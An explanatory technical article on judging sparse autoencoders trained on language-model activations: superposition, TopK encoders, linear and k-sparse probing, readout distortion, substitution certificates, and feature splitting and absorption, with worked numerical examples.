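# Measuring sparse autoencoder quality with downstream probes and the share of spurious features

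## Sparse autoencoders and what a faithful feature would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the vector of numbers that the language model computes for one word at one layer and rebuilds it from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each unit stands for a single thing the language model represents, such as Arabic script or a positive tone, so that people can interpret the active units even though they can't interpret the original numbers. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

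Judging an SAE is harder than training one, because nobody has the true list of things a language model represents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a single measure of quality in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early demonstration of the method at Anthropic, but found none that satisfied them. Researchers have relied on indirect measures instead. Some train simple classifiers on what the SAE produces and check how well they work. Others count the units that look spurious. For example, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) use a "fake feature ratio" in *FaithfulSAE*, which is the share of units that fire often on random text.

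### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation at that layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses 512-number activations from Pythia-70M and 1,024-number activations from Pythia-410M, two small open models.

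In some parts of a network, the individual numbers in an activation are natural units to interpret, which researchers call neurons. A few neurons track one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic, and an observer can infer very little from the fact that it fired.

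The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for why one neuron responds to many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) supposes that each feature, meaning a property the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. A model can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Each neuron then takes part in many features.

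Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two rare features seldom occur on the same token. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity by training tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction,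 and the network has to filter that out.

Elhage and colleagues point out that it is less certain how far this carries over to real language models. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training would favour the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Superposition may also affect features unequally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

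### The encoder, the decoder and the TopK rule

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, a large enough sample of activations might reveal the directions. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap, approximate way of attacking it. Its units are its latents, and their number, *D*, is the dictionary size. Each latent has a firing value, which changes from token to token, and a fixed direction in activation space. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a standard version, which one can write out latent by latent as

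$$z_i = \max(0,\; p_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_D d_D$$

The first line is the encoder. It compares the activation *x* with a learned pattern $p_i$ for each latent *i*, and turns negative results into zero, an operation called ReLU. The resulting vector *z*, with one firing value $z_i$ per latent, is the code. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's firing value by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds everything up. The sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The terms *b* and $c_i$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower

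$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the firing values, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser code.

Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, small. Because a count has no gradient, training penalizes the sum of firing values instead. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking every firing value a little, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the SAE therefore systematically underestimates how strongly its latents fire. Training must also hold every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by making the firing values tiny and the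 directions long.

Gao and colleagues drop the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs for each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. Take an activation *x* = (1, 2, 3), five latents, *k* = 2, offsets of zero, and an encoder whose patterns are the same as the decoder's directions:

| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | Value in the code |
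|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.2 | 0 |

Only latents 3 and 4 stay on. The reconstruction is 3 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 3), and the squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16.

With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly, though the actual value can differ slightly. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, applies ReLU before picking the top *k*, so a token with fewer than *k* positive outputs has fewer than *k* active latents. Gao and colleagues find that this rarely matters for reasonable values of *k*. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others while the average stays at the value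 the researcher chose.

Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The *FaithfulSAE* dictionaries have 12,288 to 18,432 latents, with *k* between 48 and 80. Some latents are dead, which Gao and colleagues define as not firing once in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents died without precautions, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with precautions. Any score calculated as a share of the dictionary includes these dead latents in its denominator.

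### Linear probes and their scores

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a labelled property off a vector. Alain and Bengio (2016) gave this name to linear classifiers trained on a network's layers without changing the network, and compared them to thermometers, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. For text, a researcher might collect sentences that people have labelled positive or negative, run them through a language model, average the activations over each sentence's tokens, and fit a logistic regression to the averages. The regression computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant and converts the result into a probability. Probes are useful for judging SAEs because the same method works on an SAE's code or its reconstruction.

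Accuracy, the share of correct answers on sentences outside the training set, is hard to interpret without the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test sentences are about sport, and that a probe flags 100 sentences, 60 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 92%, but a classifier that never flags anything reaches 90%. The F1 score is lower for both. It combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are about sport, here 0.6) and recall (the share of sport sentences that the probe flags, also 0.6) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The probe's F1 is therefore 0.6, while the classifier that never flags anything gets 0.

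Both scores depend on the threshold above which the probe classifies an example as positive, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

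Probe scores measure how easily a linear rule can extract information, not how much information is present. Alain and Bengio stress this distinction to explain why their probes on image classifiers mostly did better at deeper layers. Those layers cannot add information about the input, but they arrange what remains so that a linear rule can use it more easily. Similarly, an SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain anything about a label that the activation lacks, but a probe may still do better on the code if the latents happen to separate the classes well. A good score also does not prove that the network or the SAE has learned the property. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

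### Three claims in one word

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho and colleagues use "faithful" to refer to accurate reconstruction, small losses in probe accuracy, agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds, and latents that reflect what is inside the model. These uses involve at least three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the reconstruction keeps the information in the activation. A fairly direct test is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the error of always guessing the mean activation. A more demanding test puts the reconstruction back into the language model and measures how much worse the model predicts text, since even a small error can affect something the model needs. The result of this second test depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scores 98.2% when the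 damage is compared with that from setting the activation to zero, but GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Probing can also check whether the reconstruction keeps particular properties. If a probe can read sentiment from the activation but not from the reconstruction, the SAE has lost it or made it harder to find.

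A stronger claim is that each latent matches something the model represents. Cunningham and colleagues instead state the aim of dictionary learning as having a matching latent for every feature of the network. An SAE could achieve that and still contain thousands of latents that match nothing. Their aim concerns recall, whereas counting spurious latents assesses precision.

The best evidence for an individual latent comes from establishing what makes it fire and then intervening on it. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent that seemed to track Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This evidence is convincing, but it took a lot of work on a latent they had picked partly because it was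 easy to study, and that work would be hard to repeat for every latent in a large dictionary.

A faithful latent should also reflect the language model, not the text or random seed used to train the SAE. Because an SAE learns from activations on a body of text, its latents could in principle capture patterns in the text that play no part in how the model works, as Bricken and colleagues concede. Interventions like the one on the Arabic latent are evidence against this. Retraining the SAE on different text is another test. As a remedy, Cho and colleagues train the SAE on text that the model itself generates.

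Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights, then looked for latents with closely matching directions. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a counterpart. Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so it would go too far to dismiss the other 70% as spurious. The two runs may have found different parts of what the model represents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that latents which almost never recur contribute little to the reconstruction individually, but together span a subspace that does recur. Different seeds seem to produce different directions within the same subspace. Recurrence doesn't prove faithfulness either,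 because the SAEs within each study were trained on the same text, and a pattern in the text could recur as reliably as a feature of the model.

Researchers cannot directly check the latents against the model's true features because no list of those features exists, and they have not agreed on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last but admit that it is slightly circular.

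Low reconstruction error is evidence only for the first claim. If we add a sixth latent along (1, 2, 3) to the numerical example and set *k* to 1, that latent fires at about 3.74 and reconstructs the activation exactly. If we also give every other activation its own latent, the error is zero everywhere with one active latent per token, but the dictionary is just a copy of the data. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide SAE. Real dictionaries are much smaller, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found on artificial data that three of four SAE designs recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

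## Probing the reconstruction and the full code

One way to judge an SAE is to train the same kind of probe on the original activations, the code and the reconstruction, and measure how much accuracy is lost relative to the original activations. Cho and colleagues use this test to compare SAEs trained on different text.

### The three-way test

The protocol extends the earlier sentiment-probing example. One of its datasets, SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. The researchers record the activations for every sentence at one layer, usually about three quarters of the way through the model, and pass them through the SAE. They then average over each sentence's tokens (mean pooling) to get three vectors per sentence: a mean activation, a mean code and a mean reconstruction. For GPT-2 small, these contain 768, 12,288 and 768 numbers.

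The researchers then fit a separate logistic regression to each kind of vector, with at most 100,000 training samples, and measure its accuracy. The accuracy on the activations is the baseline. If the baseline is 85% and the probes reach 84% on the code and 82% on the reconstruction, the losses are one and three percentage points.

Besides SST-2, Cho and colleagues use CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), AG News (the topic of a news item) and Yelp Polarity (whether a review is positive). They average over SAEs with different random seeds. They report accuracies only for the reconstruction, and these range from 64% to 95% on three of the four tasks. Without the baseline, readers can rank the SAEs but cannot calculate how much accuracy each one lost.

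Mean pooling makes the test much less sensitive to errors on individual tokens. If the reconstruction errors on different tokens are independent and average out to zero, pooling over 25 tokens makes the typical error five times smaller. An SAE can therefore reconstruct individual tokens badly and still produce an accurate mean, although errors that push every token in the same direction do not cancel. The test also misses properties of single tokens, such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence, because averaging blurs them before probing.

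### How the three scores are related

Because the decoder is linear, there is a fixed relationship between probes on the reconstruction and probes on the code. A probe with weights *w* and constant *c* gives a reconstruction the score

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + c = (w \cdot b + c) + (w \cdot d_1)\,z_1 + \dots + (w \cdot d_D)\,z_D$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the code, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on latent *i*. In the earlier numerical example, latents 3 and 4 fired at 3 and 2.2 and gave the reconstruction (1.32, 1.76, 3). A probe with weights (1, 0, 1) gives this reconstruction a score of 4.32. The matching probe on the code has weight 1 on latent 3 and 0.6 on latent 4, so it also gives 3 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 4.32. Mean pooling preserves the match because the mean reconstruction is *b* plus the sum of each latent's direction times its mean firing value.

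Every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the code, but the reverse is not true. For GPT-2 small, a probe on the code can set 12,288 weights freely, whereas a probe on the reconstruction sets only 768, which determine the equivalent 12,288 weights on the code. An unrestricted probe on the code must therefore fit the training data at least as well. It may still do worse on new sentences, because so many weights make it easy to fit chance patterns in the training set, and because a penalty on large weights affects the two probes differently. If the code scores lower than the reconstruction, the cause is how the probe was fitted, not missing information, since the SAE builds the reconstruction from the code.

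A linear probe can do better on the code than on the activation, because the encoder is nonlinear. Suppose an activation *x* is a single number, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the label is positive for −1 and 1 but negative for 0. No single threshold separates the classes, so a linear probe on *x* gets at most two thirds right. An SAE could have two latents, one firing at max(0, *x*) and the other at max(0, −*x*). Their sum is 1 for the positive cases and 0 for the negative one, so a linear probe on the code can classify every case correctly, even though the code contains no information that *x* lacks. With decoder directions of 1 and −1, the reconstruction equals *x* exactly, so a linear probe on it again gets at most two thirds right.

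Pooling can give the code a further advantage. For example, if one sentence has two tokens with activations 1 and −1, and another has two tokens with activation 0, the mean activation is 0 for both sentences, so no probe on the mean activation can distinguish them. The mean codes, (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), still differ because the encoder processes each token before averaging. The gap between the baseline and the code therefore reflects both information the SAE has lost and information it has made easier to read, and a gap of zero may mean that the two effects have cancelled out.

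### Perfect scores from uninformative latents

An SAE can pass the test perfectly without a single interpretable latent. For example, it could have two latents for each of the *d* numbers in the activation, one that equals the number when it is positive and one that equals its absolute value when it is negative, where each is zero otherwise. Subtracting the second from the first returns the number, so the reconstruction equals the activation and the probe loses no accuracy. However, the latents are just the positive and negative halves of the original coordinates, which the SAE was supposed to improve on. Randomly chosen perpendicular axes would reconstruct the activation equally well.

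The identity map can be recognized by its L0, which is about *d*, or 768 for GPT-2 small. Some trained SAEs come fairly close to the identity map. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a TopK SAE on Pythia-160m, whose activations also have 768 dimensions, with an average of 639 latents active per token. Only 6.8% of its 16,384 latents, or about 1,100, ever fire on the evaluation text, so more than half of those are active on an average token. Its reconstruction scores 99.9% on a scale where setting the activation to zero scores 0%. A small probe loss would be unremarkable at this L0, but the same loss with 32 active latents would show that the SAE had compressed the activation well.

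Even a low L0 does not settle which latents are right. Suppose that a model represents two properties, French text and questions, as perpendicular directions, and that each is simply present or absent. The table compares a dictionary that has one latent for each property with another that has one latent for each combination:

| Sentence | Activation | Code: French, question | Code: French statement, English question, French question |
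|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| French statement | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| English question | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| French question | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.41) |

A standard ReLU encoder can produce either code. If the French-question latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so any given probe scores the same on both reconstructions. Probes for French on the full codes also tie, because with three latents, the probe can add the French-statement latent to 0.71 times the French-question latent. Yet only the two-latent dictionary contains a latent for French. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the two-latent dictionary has an L0 of 1 and the three-latent dictionary has an L0 of 0.75, so a preference for sparsity would favour the dictionary that doesn't match the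 model.

A small probe loss is evidence that the labelled property remains linearly readable at the stated L0, but not that any latent corresponds to the property or that the other latents correspond to anything.

### Small differences between SAEs

In practice, these probes also do a poor job of separating SAEs that differ substantially on other measures. Yin and colleagues replace the fixed ReLU in the encoder with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which all latents share. They copy the weights of an existing SAE and fine-tune everything while holding L0 roughly constant. One of their comparisons starts from a ReLU SAE on Pythia-160m with 16,384 latents:

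| Measure | Original SAE | Rational SAE |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 164 | 160 |
| Squared reconstruction error (× 100) | 2.12 | 1.38 |
| Increase in the language model's prediction loss | 0.258 | 0.141 |
| Latents that fire on the evaluation text | 74.4% | 98.9% |
| Mean probe accuracy, full code | 93.69% | 93.71% |

Fine-tuning cut the reconstruction error by about a third and the damage to the model's predictions by nearly half. It also brought roughly 4,000 silent latents into use. Probe accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of eight tasks from SAEBench, a public test suite for SAEs. Yin and colleagues describe this as comparable to the noise from rerunning the probe with another seed. The tasks included classifying professions in biographies, programming languages and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. On identifying the language of European Parliament speeches, both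 SAEs scored 99.96%, which left almost no room for improvement. Yin and colleagues present the probes only as a check that the better reconstruction did not reduce accuracy, and the result does not support a stronger claim.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks. It compares two SAEs on Pythia-160m with the same architecture and nearly the same L0 and reconstruction error. One was trained only to minimize reconstruction error, while the other was also penalized for changing what linear probes can predict. Deshpande trained probes for 113 labelled tasks in 60 families on the original activations, the full reconstructions and the full codes. The two SAEs had nearly the same probe scores on both the reconstructions and the codes, and probes restricted to a few latents showed no benefit from the penalty either. This is a single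 pair of SAEs, so the training objective may still matter in other cases, but the result shows that probe scores can be nearly identical even when one SAE was trained specifically to do well on linear probes.

### Which linear predictions survive compression

Deshpande's theory helps explain how SAEs can differ without a small set of tasks revealing it. It concerns readouts, meaning predictions from linear probes that a researcher refits on the reconstruction. The probes use ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. For *n* tokens, let *X* be the matrix with one activation per row, and let *y* hold the target value for each token. The fitted predictions are then $K_X y$, where

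$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

The probe's predictions for a target *y* are $K_X y$ when it uses the activations *X* and $K_{\hat{X}} y$ when it uses the reconstructions $\hat{X}$. The distortion is the squared distance between them, $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat{X}} y \rVert^2$. Neither matrix depends on *y*, so computing them once is enough to find the distortion for any labels on those tokens.

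Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have equal error and equal L0 but preserve different readouts. Take two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let λ be 0.5. The first SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the second as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both SAEs have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per token. If the target is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second, a probe on the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first token. A probe on the first SAE's output predicts 0.69 for that token, while a probe on the second SAE's output still predicts 0.5. For the opposite target, the two SAEs' results are reversed. Neither SAE is better in general, so a score on one label can't be used to predict the score on the other.

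To work out which readouts tend to survive, Deshpande considers a simplified problem in which the reconstruction may keep only a limited number of directions, with no requirement that the code be sparse. Let σ² be the summed squared size of the activations along a direction. Dropping that direction adds σ² to the reconstruction error, but it adds only

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

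to the distortion averaged over all targets. If *n*λ is 1, directions with σ² of 1, 9 and 99 have readout costs of 0.25, 0.81 and 0.98. Squared error treats losing the strongest of these as 11 times worse than losing the middle one, whereas for the average readout it is only about 1.2 times worse. Both criteria still drop the weakest direction before the others, so properties that the model writes along strong directions should survive and properties along weak directions are at risk.

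The order can change if the researcher states in advance which properties matter. On synthetic data with a group of deliberately weak features, giving their readouts extra weight during training reduced their distortion by about a quarter, with no observed increase in reconstruction error. The test used feature combinations that had not appeared in training, but they came from the same group, so the protection may not extend to features outside it.

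Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 31 active per token. The penalty reduced average readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% and slightly lowered reconstruction error. For randomly generated targets, 67% to 69% of readouts were noticeably better with the penalty and 9% to 10% were noticeably worse. Unlike benchmark labels, these targets have no particular meaning. Benchmark accuracy may hardly move because labels such as language and sentiment mostly follow strong directions, which ordinary SAEs already preserve, but neither study tests this explanation directly.

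### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The researcher refits all of these probes after compression, while the language model's weights stay fixed. If an SAE returned −*x* for every activation *x*, a new probe could reverse the signs of its weights and score exactly as before, but the later layers of the model would receive an input pointing the wrong way. Deshpande proves more generally that ridge readouts keep all their predictions whenever the reconstructions are a rotated or mirrored copy of the activations, however large the reconstruction error. The training objective therefore keeps the ordinary error term alongside the readout penalty.

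Putting the reconstruction back into the unchanged model is therefore a stricter test. On ordinary web text, the SAEs with the readout penalty did slightly better than the matched SAEs without it, with output distributions 1% to 3% closer to the original model's. They did worse on indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. GPT-2 small solves 99.7% of these prompts without an SAE. With the reconstructions in place, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower for the SAEs with the penalty than for those without it, even though the penalty preserved more readouts on average.

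Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the same substitution into a formal bound, which they call a certificate. They collect the latents that fire on a calibration text, run the model on reconstructions that use only this pool of latents, and show that

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \varepsilon + \Delta\eta$$

Here *R*(*M*) is the original model's expected prediction loss on new text, and *R*(*h*) is its expected loss when it runs on the restricted reconstructions. ε is the average change in loss due to reconstruction, and η is the share of new text samples that need a latent from outside the pool. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, which is finite because every prediction is averaged with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Estimating these quantities from a finite sample adds a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

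They count a certificate as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. At layer 30 of that model, the measured terms are 6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 × 0.0029, or about 7.17 bits, so the certificate passes easily with enough data. Earlier layers do much worse:

| Layer | Loss on reconstructions (original: 5.29 bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Certificate with unlimited data |
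|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 bits | 0.8% | 26.29 bits |
| 16 | 10.72 bits | 18.1% | 17.05 bits |
| 24 | 7.90 bits | 46.6% | 10.72 bits |
| 30 | 6.21 bits | 67.0% | 7.17 bits |

None of the four layers tested between 4 and 16 can produce an informative certificate, partly because errors grow as they pass through the network. A few layers after the substitution, the differences between the original and substituted activations had increased sharply for early layers but stayed nearly flat for late ones. A refitted probe at the SAE's own layer cannot detect this growth. The depth pattern may be specific to this model and its SAEs, since it was much weaker in GPT-2 small. Some of the damage could also come from keeping only the largest firing values for each token, even for SAEs trained under a different rule.

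This test measures something stricter than probing does, but it is easy to pass. The certificate at layer 30 is informative even though the model's top prediction changes on a third of tokens. Comparing the outputs directly is more useful for judging an SAE than checking whether it passes.

In another experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal shuffled the latents with one fixed permutation, so that each firing value went to some other latent's direction. The shuffle left L0 and the firing values unchanged but substantially increased the damage to predictions in all three models they tested. A full-code probe refitted after the same shuffle would be just as accurate as before, because it could shuffle its weights to match, while the language model's weights are fixed.

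The authors note that sensitivity to shuffling does not show that the latents are interpretable, since a dictionary of meaningless directions could be just as sensitive. Comparing the model's outputs does not show this either. The identity map leaves every output unchanged, and the two dictionaries for French and questions produce identical reconstructions and therefore identical outputs.

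## Probing with a few latents, and the comparison with ordinary probes

A probe limited to one latent can distinguish the two dictionaries for French and questions, which probes on the full code could not do. In the dictionary with one latent per property, the French latent alone classifies every sentence correctly. In the dictionary with one latent per combination, the latent for French questions does not fire on French statements, so a probe for French that uses only this latent gets 75% right if the four kinds of sentence are equally common. No other single latent does better, and the probe needs both French latents to reach 100%.

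Researchers call this test k-sparse probing, where *k* is the number of latents the probe may use. This *k* is unrelated to the *k* of a TopK SAE, which sets how many latents can fire on each token.

### Choosing the latents

The researcher runs labelled texts through the language model, encodes the activations with the SAE, and reduces each text to a single code, either by pooling over the tokens or by taking the last token's code. The next step is to rank the latents by how differently they fire on the two classes in the training set. A common score for latent *i* is

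$$s_i = \left| \bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-} \right|$$

where $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ are its mean firing values on positive and negative examples. The researcher keeps the *k* latents with the highest scores, fits a logistic regression to their firing values, and tests it on new texts.

Suppose latent A averages 1.8 on positive film reviews and 0.1 on negative ones, latent B averages 0.2 and 0.9, and latent C averages 0.5 on both. Their scores are 1.7, 0.7 and 0. With *k* = 1 the probe uses only A. With *k* = 2 it also uses B, which gets a negative weight because it fires more on negative reviews.

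This ranking favours latents with large firing values. A latent that fires at 20 on 30% of positive texts and 20% of negative ones scores 2, although it barely separates the classes. A latent that fires at 1 on every positive text and never on a negative one separates them perfectly but scores only 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem because it ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much a latent's firing value reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever its scale. Another option is to fit a logistic regression to all the latents with an L1 penalty on the weights, and to raise the penalty until only about *k* weights are nonzero.

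Probe results also depend on how a latent's activations are pooled across tokens. If a latent has an activation of 8 on one token of a 40-token text and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.2 and its maximum is 8, but its value on the last token is probably 0. Latents that respond to individual words therefore do badly in tests that use only the last token.

With *k* = 1, the logistic regression can do little more than set a threshold on one latent's activation, so its AUROC depends only on how well that activation ranks the examples. This tests whether a single latent captures the concept. As *k* grows, the probe can combine many latents to recover the concept, and when *k* equals the dictionary size it is the full-code probe again, which even uninformative latents can pass. Only scores at small *k* are therefore evidence about individual latents.

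### From neurons to two benchmarks

Before sparse probes were used on SAEs, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied them to the neurons of language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, setting *k* = 1 to find single neurons that track one property.

Gao and colleagues used one-latent probes to judge SAEs. They collected 61 binary classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a separate logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest prediction loss, so they didn't need to rank the latents first. Their probes read the encoder output before the TopK rule, which shows how strongly a latent would have fired even where the rule set it to zero. On GPT-2 small, the results improved and then worsened as they let more latents fire per token. On GPT-4, the results improved throughout SAE training, although the training used no labels. The best latents also did much better than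 the best single numbers in the activation, but this is a weak baseline because an ordinary probe can combine all the numbers.

Researchers now mainly use two versions of the test, both part of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The default version has five datasets, some with several tasks, in which the probe identifies attributes such as a text's language or a person's profession. The other version, sae-probes, was added later and covers 113 datasets. It fits an L1-penalized logistic regression and sets the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which tests several strengths on held-out parts of the training data. Its software package, *SAE Probes*, can also train ordinary probes on the same activations to provide a baseline for the SAE's score.

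Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both versions on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google:

| Version | Mean accuracy, *k* = 1 | Mean accuracy, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench default (5 datasets) | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| sae-probes (113 datasets) | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Adding four latents raises the score by 13 percentage points in the default version but by less than four in sae-probes. Both rows use the same SAE, so the gap comes from the datasets and the way each version fits its probes, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. Chanin rates sae-probes as the most reliable of the SAEBench scores in the audit, though it still separates variants of a single SAE design poorly.

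### Split and absorbed concepts

An SAE can represent a concept accurately and still score badly at *k* = 1 if it divides the concept among several latents. This is called feature splitting, and it tends to appear as dictionaries grow. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for words that begin with L, while a larger one has separate latents for capital and lower-case L.

Absorption is a less tidy failure, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role. Suppose the model represents "begins with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions, and the token "lion" contains both at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both to fire, with values that sum to 2. If the lion latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the token by itself, firing at 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser,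 so training favours this solution. The latent for words beginning with L then does not fire on "lion".

The two problems affect the scores differently. Take a test set with 1,000 words that begin with L, and suppose that none of the latents below fires on any other word:

| How the SAE represents "begins with L" | F1, *k* = 1 | F1, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One latent fires on all 1,000 words | 1 | 1 |
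| Splitting: one latent fires on 600 lower-case words, another on 400 capitalized ones | 0.75 | 1 |
| Absorption: a general latent fires on 900 words, and 20 specific latents fire on 5 words each | 0.947 | 0.950 |

When a concept is split, the probe's score jumps once it gains the missing latent. Absorption lowers the score less at first, but the probe would need all 21 latents to recover the loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the jump to detect splitting, counting a concept as split when one more latent raises F1 by more than a set threshold. In its tests on first letters with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, the score for L jumped between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, while the score for N hardly changed. Sparser SAEs split concepts more often, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

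A low score at *k* = 1 is therefore ambiguous. The model may represent capital and lower-case L as two features, as Chanin suggests. If so, the label combines them, and the test penalizes an SAE for correctly separating them. Absorption is harder to defend, because the general latent then has exceptions that nobody would guess from the words on which it fires.

The design of the SAE can also cause splitting. Most SAEs allow only positive firing values, so a two-sided property such as male versus female needs two latents. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, keep the values that are largest in absolute value, so one latent can fire positively for "man" and negatively for "woman". They report better results than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs across seven probing and steering tasks on four language models. (JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold.) How much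 this helps one-latent probes depends on the task. If every text is about either a man or a woman, for example, a latent that fires only for men already separates them.

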